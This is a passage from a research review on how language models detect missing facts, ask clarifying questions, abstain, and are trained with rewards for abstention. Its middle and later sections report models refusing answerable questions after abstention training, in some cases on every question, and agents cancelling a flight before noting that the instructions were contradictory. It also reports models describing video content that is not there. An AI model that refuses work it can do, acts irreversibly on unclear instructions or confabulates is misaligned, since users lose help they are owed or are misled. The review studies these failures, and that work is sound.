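The grader should also check what a reply claims to have observed. Pramono and colleagues classified about 100 confabulations from each of six models and found that 87% to 99% described things that were not in the video. The automatic labels matched human ones 93% of the time. This check requires access to the source, because Asadi and colleagues found that descriptions of missing images look just like descriptions of real ones.

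A grader should mark "The notice period is one month" wrong even if the lease's missing page later confirms it, because the answer presents a guess as a term of the lease. "Page 5 is missing, but one month is common" suggests the same period without claiming that the lease specifies it.

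## Asking for the fact that would settle the question

The reply about the lease is useful because it names page 5, so the tenant knows what to look for. An assistant in conversation with the user can also ask for the missing fact, if it can tell which fact that is.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests this ability separately. It treats a problem as a set of variables, some with known values, and constraints that link them. A problem is underspecified if the known values and constraints don't determine the value of the target variable. In QuestBench's underspecified problems, learning one more value is always enough to determine the target.

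Suppose a user wants to know y and supplies the following:

y = a + b

b = c × d

a = 3, c = 2

The problem also mentions a variable e, which appears in neither equation, and gives no value for d or e. We can find the right question by working backwards from y. It depends on a, which we know, and b, which we don't. b depends on c, which we know, and d, which nothing in the problem determines. The model should therefore ask for d. If the user replies that d is 4, then b is 8 and y is 11. Asking for a, c or e wouldn't help, because a and c are already known and e doesn't affect y. By Li and colleagues' definition, asking for b would also work, but a user who knows d may never have calculated b.

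### From one missing fact to several

QuestBench has four families of problems. Logic-Q gives rules about an imaginary person's character and asks whether she has a certain trait. Planning-Q describes part of an arrangement of blocks and asks for the shortest series of moves to a goal. GSM-Q consists of school mathematics problems with a number removed, and GSME-Q consists of such problems written as equations. The model chooses its question from a list.

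| | Logic-Q | Planning-Q | GSME-Q | GSM-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 50% | 42% | 98% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37% | 47% | 97% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 8% | 95% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 24% | 97% | 87% |
| Search program, up to ten steps | 99.8% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The mathematics problems are probably easier because they are small, with an average of 3.5 variables compared with 38 in Logic-Q.

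Li and colleagues argue that choosing the question is a separate skill from solving the problem. When they kept only the logic problems for which a model had solved at least one completed version, the scores barely changed. But this filter is weak because the answers are only true or false, so a guess often passes. Google's small Gemma 2 2B passed on 1,101 of the 1,150 problems, although it almost never chose the right question.

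*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* provides better evidence. It extends QuestBench to problems that lack up to four facts and tests newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models solved the logic problems when they were given all the missing facts, so when they failed, it was because they had not obtained those facts. School equations with several missing numbers had become too easy to be informative.

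The models almost never mistook an incomplete logic problem for a complete one. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated how many were missing about four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model identified the right pair more than 40% of the time. Telling them the number of missing facts helped only a little. In conversation, they often stopped asking too soon. Models that asked a poor first question but a useful second one got enough information nearly as often as those that started well.

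### Choosing between questions

When several questions could help, a model can compare how far each is expected to narrow the possibilities. The shopper who spent $10 has one, two, three or four oranges, with eight, six, four or two apples. If the four baskets are equally likely, our uncertainty, or entropy, is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The value of a question is then

expected information gain = entropy before the answer − average entropy after it

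| Question | Baskets left | Average number left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of apples even? | always 4 | 4 | 0 bits |
| Were there exactly four oranges? | 1 if yes, 3 if no | 2.5 | 0.81 bits |
| Were there more than two oranges? | 2 either way | 2 | 1 bit |
| How many pieces of fruit were there? | always 1 | 1 | 2 bits |

The best yes-or-no question splits the possible baskets evenly. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) uses this rule to decide what to ask someone searching for a picture. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) applies it to a version of Battleship and allows for wrong answers. If the shopper misremembers one time in ten, the answer to "Were there more than two oranges?" gives 0.53 bits of information instead of 1.

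We should measure a question's gain on the answer the user needs, because the question that reveals most about the basket isn't always the most useful. Suppose the shopper's friend needs four apples for a pie. "Were there exactly four oranges?" settles whether there are enough apples, because only the basket with four oranges has fewer than four apples. "Were there more than two oranges?" reveals more about the basket, but a "yes" leaves it unclear whether there are enough apples. The gain on whether the friend can make the pie is 0.81 bits for the first question and 0.31 for the second.

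Even the newest models have trouble asking about the facts that matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models planning tasks in which a simulated operator knew facts that the agent's records lacked. A solver calculated which facts would change the best plan. In one task, the best plan changes if vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, but not if vehicle 2 has a similar deadline.

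GPT-6.1 Sol did best, but its first plan was impossible to carry out on 58% of the tasks. On a scale from 0 for an optimal plan to 1 for an impossible one, its average loss was 0.03 when it received every fact and 0.60 when it had to ask. The three models that regularly asked questions discovered relevant facts only 5 to 12 percentage points more often than similar irrelevant ones. Asking more questions did not solve this. On one group of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

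The test is harsher than many workplaces because the operator doesn't answer general questions such as "Any other constraints?" A real colleague might well mention the deadline in response.

### When the wording leaves the answer open

Sometimes the missing fact is what the user meant. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a real benchmark question. Even complete records of the clubs' finances wouldn't settle it, because the question doesn't specify which championship, which year or what counts as rich. The wording of the question about the new fallout game also leaves its answer open.

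Huang and colleagues used a small language model to sort 3,824 questions from four widely used benchmarks. The share it classed as underspecified ranged from 16% in TriviaQA to 53% in FRAMES. These shares are rough because the classifier was right on only 71% of one labeled set and 77% of a smaller, expert-checked set.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower on the underspecified questions in all four benchmarks. After another model made these questions precise, GPT-4o's score on the HotpotQA ones rose from 34.6% to 56.7%. The rewriter had seen the correct answers and may have included hints, so Huang and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound. Still, some of the models' apparent errors were probably correct answers to a different reading of the question. A benchmark that accepts only one reading also gives no credit for asking which one the user meant.

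Models rarely ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. But when the models had to answer the same questions, they asked for clarification in at most about 5% of their replies.

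Retrieved passages made clarifying questions even rarer. They raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but didn't make the models better at recognizing the ambiguity. Su and Cardie suggest that models take the presence of a passage as a sign that the question is answerable. Joren and colleagues found something similar for insufficient context.

The title overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and recognized only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous questions. The prompt also told the models to answer, which discourages asking, and all ten models are now old. But Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) had already seen this pattern in *CLAM*, where versions of GPT-3 could detect ambiguous questions but rarely asked about them. They suspected that the training data contained few dialogues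 with clarifying questions.

### What a question costs

Asking takes the user's time, so a model that asks about everything is also a poor assistant. We can extend Chow's rule to compare the costs. Suppose the model's best interpretation has probability p of being right, and a question costs c points and always gets a clear answer. Acting now still earns p(1 + L) − L on average, where L is the penalty for a mistake. Asking first earns 1 − c, so asking is better when

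c < (1 − p)(1 + L)

With p = 0.8, a question is worth asking if the penalty for asking is below 0.4 points when L = 1, or below 2 points when L = 9.

A model has less reason to ask when the user can easily correct a wrong action. If a correction loses k points, acting first earns 1 − (1 − p)k on average, and asking is better only when c < (1 − p)k. With p = 0.8, this means a correction must lose more than five times as many points as the question. A model can therefore guess which font someone wants for a draft, but it should ask which account to close.

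*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model assign probabilities to the user's possible intentions, simulate the replies to each candidate question, and ask only if the expected benefit exceeds the penalty for asking. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty, this method did at least as well as the best manually tuned alternative.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility of corrections. On household tasks, its method satisfied 56% to 59% of the simulated users' preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. Ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Like Chow's rule, both methods work only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

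Training can make models ask more, but it can also make them ask when they don't need to. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on dialogues that began with an incomplete question. Before the final turn, the rewards were:

- 1 point for asking about all the missing facts, or 0.8 for asking about some of them
- −0.8 for a question that targeted none of them
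- −2 for answering too early

On a version of QuestBench's mathematics problems, the model's accuracy rose from 32% to 54%. On another benchmark, it asked a clarifying question for 94% of vague requests, up from 65%, but it handled only 62.5% of clear requests without a question, down from 100%. All the published rates for clear requests are multiples of one eighth, so the test may have included only eight such requests. We would still expect this reward to cause a drop, because a model trained only on incomplete questions never learns when to answer immediately.

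The skill may also be narrow. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained models to imitate a program that picks the most informative question, but the improvement did not transfer to tasks left out of training.

### Agents that act before they ask

A wrong assumption is much more harmful when it leads to an action that can't be undone. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for one change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

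Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete, but only 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask. They did best when they lacked a necessary tool and worst when sources contradicted each other. Newer models may do better, but Liu and colleagues found that models that improved at completing tasks did not reliably improve at abstaining.

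Agents were no more careful with tasks that called for changing something than with tasks that called only for a report, though by the cost rule above they should have been. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of the first kind and 61.8% of the second. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. When a problem came to light only during a task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the evidence of it.

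An agent that stops should tell the user why. In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have abstained, it avoided the harmful action but didn't explicitly refuse or ask for clarification. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends that an agent name the exact field it lacks. If a payroll tool needs an employee number, an amount and a reason, and the request omits the reason, the agent should ask for the reason. If the agent can't confirm that an earlier step worked, it should check, and hand over to a person if the check fails. Before a high-impact action, it should state what it will change and wait for approval.

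### Answering for each case

A model can sometimes give a conditional answer instead of asking or guessing. In the example with y, it can reply, "y is 3 + 2d, so if d is 4, y is 11." This answer is complete and correct, and the user can substitute the value of d without another exchange. It also works when the user has to look up d or can't reply immediately.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has the model respond to an ambiguous request with up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. It suggests that a clarifying question may be better when there are more than five. The limit is sensible, because a user would probably rather answer a question than read 20 answers to find the right one.

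Conditional answers work less well for actions, since an agent can't both cancel a flight and keep it. It can still take the steps common to all interpretations of the request, such as checking seat availability on later flights, and ask before it cancels anything.

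## Signals of answerability inside the model

An assistant can ask for a missing fact only if it detects that the fact is missing. Its replies do not always reveal whether it has, because a model may detect a gap and answer anyway, as some reasoning traces show. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the computation that produced the reply.

### Probes and AUROC

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called a hidden state. At the last token of the prompt, the hidden state can reflect the whole question, but the model hasn't written any of its reply yet. A linear probe gives each number h a weight w and adds up the results:

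score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + b

To choose the probe's weights, researchers run the language model on questions labeled answerable or unanswerable, record the hidden states, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label. This does not change the language model. If the probe can separate answerable from unanswerable questions that it was not trained on, the hidden states must contain information related to answerability that a weighted sum can extract.

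The usual measure of success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unanswerable question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one. Suppose three unanswerable questions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three answerable ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The unanswerable question scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is mostly backwards.

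AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all six scores rose by 0.5 on a new set of questions, the AUROC would still be 0.78, but a rule that flags every score above 0.5 would flag all six. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still be a poor basis for deciding when to abstain.

### Do different kinds of gap look alike?

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a separate paper from the study of images and documents with the same title, trained probes on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They used six datasets, two for each of three reasons why a question can be unanswerable:

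- The question leaves out a fact. Both datasets contain mathematics problems, and one consists of the edited competition problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*.
- The passage leaves out a fact. These datasets are SQuAD 2.0 and a version of Musique.
- Nobody knows the answer. The datasets SelfAware and KUQ contain such questions as "Did we invent math or discover it?"

When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the probes' average AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. Probes also worked when trained on one dataset and tested on another of the same kind, scoring 0.77 to 0.97 across the two mathematics sets and 0.77 to 0.90 across the two passage sets. Word cues can't explain much of this, because two of these four datasets pair each unanswerable item with a nearly identical answerable one. On those two, a classifier that used only word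 frequencies scored 0.24 and 0.48.

Probes trained on SelfAware scored about 0.995 on other SelfAware questions but only 0.46 to 0.57, close to guessing, on the edited competition problems. These scores don't establish that questions nobody can answer have a signal of their own, because SelfAware's two kinds of question also differ in style. The answerable ones came from ordinary trivia sets, while people wrote the unanswerable ones separately, and word frequencies alone distinguish them with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe could therefore do well on SelfAware by recognizing trivia questions, which would be useless for mathematics. KUQ has the same flaw, so it can't serve as a check.

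Kamiński and colleagues therefore removed the part of the hidden states that they could predict from word frequencies. New probes still scored 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware, so style wasn't the whole signal. But on the competition problems, these probes now scored 0.77 to 0.80 in three of the six models and 0.53 to 0.63 in the other three. The apparent separation also depended on which layer the researchers used and how they scaled the hidden states. So we don't know whether models represent "nobody knows this" differently from "the problem leaves this out". To find out, researchers would need answerable and unanswerable questions written in the same style.

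Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found some evidence of a signal shared by different kinds of unanswerable questions. They computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for answerable passage questions from the average for unanswerable ones. This direction also helped identify subjective questions and questions without a scientific consensus, though one of the test sets was SelfAware, so question style may have helped. The direction's recall of unanswerable questions fell by an average of 7.4% on passage datasets not used to compute it, compared with 30.2% for a trained probe.

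Predicting whether a model will answer wrongly is harder than detecting missing information. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 4B to predict its errors on medical questions. The probes reached an AUROC of only 0.62, which fell to 0.56 on medical datasets left out of training. When transferred between medical questions and reading comprehension, the probes did no better than chance.

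### When has the user said enough?

In a conversation, a question can start out underdetermined and become answerable as the user adds facts. To test whether probes can detect this change, Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations, with 1,661 turns in total, in which the user reveals one fact per turn. The tasks involve school mathematics, short programs and sentences based on records. The researchers label a turn underspecified if the user has not yet revealed every essential fact. In about a fifth of the conversations, the user reveals the last essential fact before the final turn, so a probe can't label every turn correctly just by detecting the final one.

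Probes trained on single questions failed this test. In three of the four models tested, they scored 0.20 to 0.55 in the middle and later layers, where they had worked best before, so they often ranked the turns backwards. In 74% to 98% of conversations, they indicated too early that the user had said enough, usually by one or two turns.

New probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93. Much of that score came from the turn's position, because later turns are more likely to be complete. When the researchers compared only turns at the same position, the probes averaged about 0.80, and a classifier that used word frequencies in the user's messages reached 0.79. The hidden states contain the information, but this is weak evidence that the models computed anything beyond what the users' words reveal.

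The researchers then used these probes as a gate. When a probe estimates at least a 50% chance that information is missing, the model must ask a clarifying question instead of answering. A simulated user replies with the hidden fact that fits the question, if there is one. In one conversation, Maria wants to know how much money she will raise by selling muffins:

| Turn | New fact | Enough to answer? | Estimated chance of a gap | Qwen3.5-9B's reply |
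|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She made 6 trays | No | 99.5% | Asks how many muffins are on each tray |
| 2 | Each tray holds 12 | No | 79% | Asks for the price |
| 3 | Each muffin costs $2 | No | 35% | Answers $144 |
| 4 | She donates a quarter of them | Yes | 40% | Corrects the answer to $108 |

Between 74% and 88% of the gate's interruptions came at underspecified turns, compared with 54% to 58% for a gate that interrupted equally often but at random. The probe gate caught 68% to 90% of the underspecified turns. But this better timing didn't reliably lead to better results, as the share of conversations that ended in success shows:

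| | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Restating all the user's messages before the final answer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |
| Probe gate | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Gate with the true labels | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Gate with random timing | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
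| Gate that asks until no facts are left | 82.0% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 91.5% |

The probe gate clearly beat ordinary replies for Granite and Gemma, made Qwen worse, and made no clear difference for Ministral. It never beat the simple prompting method of restating the user's messages.

Kamiński and colleagues attribute most of the remaining loss to how models use clarifications. Replacing the probe with the true labels raised success by at most 8 percentage points, and Qwen still did worse than with ordinary replies. Turns that the gate missed did little harm, because the models usually corrected a premature answer when the next fact arrived, as in the muffin example. In 62% to 77% of the gated conversations, the model asked at least one question that none of the hidden facts could answer.

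This conclusion is reasonable, but the true labels may not mark the best time to stop asking. The gate that stopped the questions only when no facts were left outperformed the true-label gate in all four models, even though the extra facts were supposed to be redundant. Nobody could use this gate in practice, because it requires the number of facts remaining. The researchers also limited replies to 384 tokens, which may have cut off some correct answers. In an earlier run on the same conversations, 63% of Gemma's replies reached that limit.

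On single questions, the gate did worse than a one-line instruction to abstain, mainly because its cutoff did not carry over to new kinds of question. When the researchers trained the probes without the kind of question being tested, the gates for Qwen and Granite flagged 94% to 99% of mathematics problems and no SQuAD questions. The probes' rankings were still useful, because within each dataset they usually ordered the questions better than chance.

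### Changing the activations

A probe can't show whether a model uses the information that the probe finds. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the reply changes.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, did this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before writing its first word, a model gives every possible token a score. The researchers define

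margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

A positive margin favors answering, and the sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower on unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive on 27% of them.

The margin is roughly a sum of contributions from a model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. To find the parts that matter most, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each part's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. They trained these multipliers to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure toward all 1s or all 0s. The parts whose multipliers resisted this pressure make up what the paper calls the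 commit-abstain circuit, typically about 5% of the model. Parts that favor answering tend to be in earlier layers, while those that favor abstaining come later and are often too weak to outweigh them.

Strengthening the abstaining parts by up to three times reduced the false certainty rate from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised unnecessary abstention from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the answering parts raised the false certainty rate to 41.8% and reduced unnecessary abstention to 21.0%. By these figures, the decision signal (answer recall minus the false certainty rate) stayed between 0.37 and 0.39 in all three cases. The interventions changed how readily the models answered but did not improve their choice of when to answer.

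Surprisingly, removing the answering parts made the model switch from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%). It also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed random parts. The answering parts must therefore also help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so they do more than promote an answer that later parts can suppress.

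Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network to judge answerability from the separate contributions of the circuit's parts. It was right 81% of the time, versus 69% for the margin, and it reduced unnecessary abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network that used random parts did no better than the margin, so the circuit's separate contributions contain information that is lost when the model adds them up. But some of the gain may come from differences in style, because KUQ was one of the three datasets.

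Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether changing a model's confidence changes how often it abstains. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They chose 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as a high-confidence direction. Without intervention, the model abstained on 28.2% of 500 other questions. Adding the direction lowered this to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised it to 66.5%. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision.

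That split is hard to interpret because they measured confidence partly by the probability of the abstention option, so the direction may just encode the tendency to abstain. The extra abstentions were also not very selective. As the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on those answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Every question had a correct option, so low confidence reflected gaps in the model's knowledge rather than in the evidence.

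Pramono and colleagues studied missing evidence more directly, using physics videos and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B. They trained a probe on videos in which a wall hides the outcome and tested it on flawed questions about complete videos of other scenes. The AUROC was 0.91, and still 0.87 on only the cases in which the model had confabulated. The probe can't have relied on the wall, because the complete videos don't have one. But this was the best of 12 such transfers, and the worst scored only 0.57, even though the researchers chose the best layer for each after seeing the results.

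Pramono and colleagues then took the average difference between the model's activations on unanswerable and answerable videos and added it to the activations at one layer. With an ordinary prompt, the model still abstained on only 1% of answerable videos. With a prompt that allowed "I don't know", the same intervention raised abstention on answerable videos from 11% to 54%. The researchers conclude that models encode a restraint that they don't express, and that an ordinary prompt can block it. The ordinary prompt didn't block it in another model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video, where a similar intervention raised abstention from 13% to 50%.

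Steering may help least with the most confident errors. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three models toward "unknown" on factual questions the models had answered wrongly. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points when a model's wrong answer varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points when the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. In tests on truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detected a property was almost never the one that best changed the model's behavior.

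A direction that changes abstention may not be specific to missing information either. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. In one example, they asked Qwen3-4B who played a nonexistent character. The model did not recognize the name and expressed uncertainty. After they subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named an actress who also does not exist.

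### From a readable signal to recognition

When a prompt supplies all the evidence, the prompt itself determines whether the question is answerable. On SILICA, for example, a program that reads only the prompt classifies every query correctly. This makes it less surprising that a probe can find a signal of answerability inside the model. A successful probe shows that the model has put this information, or something correlated with it, into a form that a weighted sum of its activations can recover.

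If a probe detects a gap and the model confabulates anyway, we can't conclude that the model recognized the gap and concealed it. The probe may be responding to style, as with SelfAware, and its signal may be too weak to settle individual cases. With an AUROC of 0.81, the probe will rate a randomly chosen unanswerable question as more answerable than a randomly chosen answerable one about 19% of the time.

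Steering shows that a direction can affect the reply, but a direction that encoded general reluctance to answer would also affect it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Kumaran asked models for their confidence in an answer and later let them stand by the answer or withdraw it. Stated confidence generally predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In two Gemma models, the hidden state just after the answer already predicted the decision, before any prompt mentioned abstaining. This state seems to reflect the model's readiness to commit more than the quality of the evidence.

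A signal would be better evidence of recognition if it changed when someone removed or restored a necessary fact, but not when only the wording changed. Strengthening that signal should also improve the decision signal, not just make the model abstain more. SILICA would be a demanding test because the wording of its prompts doesn't reveal whether a query can be answered, and the same facts settle one query but not another. If a probe did well on SILICA with a model that answers every query, that would be good evidence that the model works out what the facts leave open but doesn't report it.

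## Rewards that rank abstaining above a wrong answer

Even if a model can detect a missing fact, its training has to favor abstaining when it does. The usual reward for reinforcement learning doesn't, because it scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Researchers at Meta and two American universities first released the paper in September 2025.

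Suppose a model writes four replies to a question. One is correct, one abstains and two are wrong. GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean:

| | Usual reward | Minus the mean | TruthRL reward | Minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | +0.75 | +1 | +1.25 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Each wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |

Under the usual two-level reward, the abstention and both errors are 0.25 below the mean. Under TruthRL's three-level reward, the mean is −0.25, so the abstention is 0.25 above it and each error is 0.75 below. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.83 gives advantages of +1.51 for the correct answer, +0.30 for the abstention and −0.90 for each error.

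If two replies were correct and only one wrong, the mean reward would be +0.25 and training would discourage the abstention. So TruthRL encourages abstaining exactly when wrong replies outnumber correct ones, which matches Chow's threshold of 50% for a penalty of 1.

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. These are the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on new CRAG questions, with retrieved documents:

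| | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7% | 0% | 49.3% |
| Fine-tuning with some "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 18.5% | 33.1% |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

Training with TruthRL more than halved the model's wrong answers and increased its correct ones. The two-level reward produced slightly more correct answers than TruthRL but almost eliminated abstention. On hard questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time.

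Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining and concluded that zero works best. Raising the reward to 0.5 increased abstention to 33.7% and reduced wrong answers to 15.8%, but correct answers fell to 50.5%. They measured success as the share correct minus the share wrong, which gives no credit for abstaining. If each abstention were worth half a point, the reward of 0.5 would score 51.6 points and the reward of zero 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much an abstention is worth to the user.

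The same reward can also affect two models very differently. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining on medical exam questions, keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If abstaining earns r, answering has a higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct | Granite 2B: abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct | Qwen3 4B: abstained |
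|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% | 0% | 61% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% | 7% | 60% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 78% | 56% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 41% |

The questions had four options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, guessing was on average no worse than abstaining, and neither model abstained. At +0.3, IBM's Granite stopped answering altogether, which is harder to justify. When the reward was zero, about 71% of the answers it still gave were right, above the 65% accuracy at which answering beats abstaining at +0.3. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but chance can't explain why Granite abstained on every question.

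### How abstaining takes over

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) traces this problem to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If three replies are wrong and one abstains, the three-level reward gives the abstention an advantage of +1.73. Lowering the reward for abstaining from 0 to −0.9 wouldn't change that, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks along with the gap between the two rewards.

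Early in training, these were the most common groups that affected abstention, so the model learned to abstain before it learned to find more of the correct answers. With small training batches, it soon abstained on every question. Every advantage was then zero, so learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, a paper from August 2026, explain why a model has trouble getting out. Let p be the probability that it answers instead of abstaining, and m the average score of its answers. With a basic reinforcement learning method, the push toward or away from answering is proportional to

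p(1 − p) × m

At p = 0.5, the first factor is 0.25. At p = 0.001, it is about 0.001, so the push toward answering is about 250 times weaker, even if answering has become worthwhile. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving too far from the original model. Che and colleagues prove that this penalty's pull contains the same factor, so it also weakens as p approaches zero and may not restore the habit of answering.

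In their analysis, collapse requires three conditions: answering every question loses points on average, the questions share an internal signal, so that learning to abstain on hard ones affects easy ones, and the model can choose to abstain during training. Average reward rises from a negative number to zero as the model stops answering, so the collapse looks like improvement on the usual training curve.

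They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, though the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to reply. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7B model, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps. It recovered on many questions, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

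GRPO also distorts the confidence threshold for answering. In a group of eight responses with seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's advantage is √7 ≈ +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. A developer who sets the penalty at 9 to get a threshold of 90% is therefore training with a threshold of 50% in such a group.

Che and colleagues' models used their first token to choose whether to abstain, but collapse also occurs when a model reasons first. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K problems, where about 70% of its answers were right. At that accuracy, answering everything breaks even when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.701/0.299 ≈ 2.34. At four times that penalty, the model abstained on at least 99% of problems, including all those it had solved eight times out of eight before training. At a quarter of that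 penalty, it abstained on 1% to 3%. Chow's rule would have separated the problems the model answered reliably from those it didn't in both cases, but the model's choice to abstain depended mostly on its average accuracy.

Average accuracy also helps explain the other results. Before training, Llama got more CRAG questions right than wrong when it had documents, and TruthRL worked well. On Natural Questions, the benchmark Gao and colleagues used, Llama initially got 38.7% of questions right and 55.3% wrong, and the three-level reward raised abstention to 53.6%. Granite began with slightly more wrong answers than right, while Qwen3 4B began with more than twice as many right answers as wrong.

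### Changing the reward as the model learns

KARL adjusts the reward to what the model can currently do. If at least one reply in a group is correct, correct replies earn +1 and all others, including abstentions, earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

This alone would still favor abstaining early on, so training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use the two-level reward, under which a group of errors and abstentions has no effect. The second stage applies the new reward to every question. These are Gao and colleagues' results on Natural Questions:

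| | Llama: correct | Llama: abstained | Llama: wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: correct | Qwen2.5 7B: abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Two-level reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
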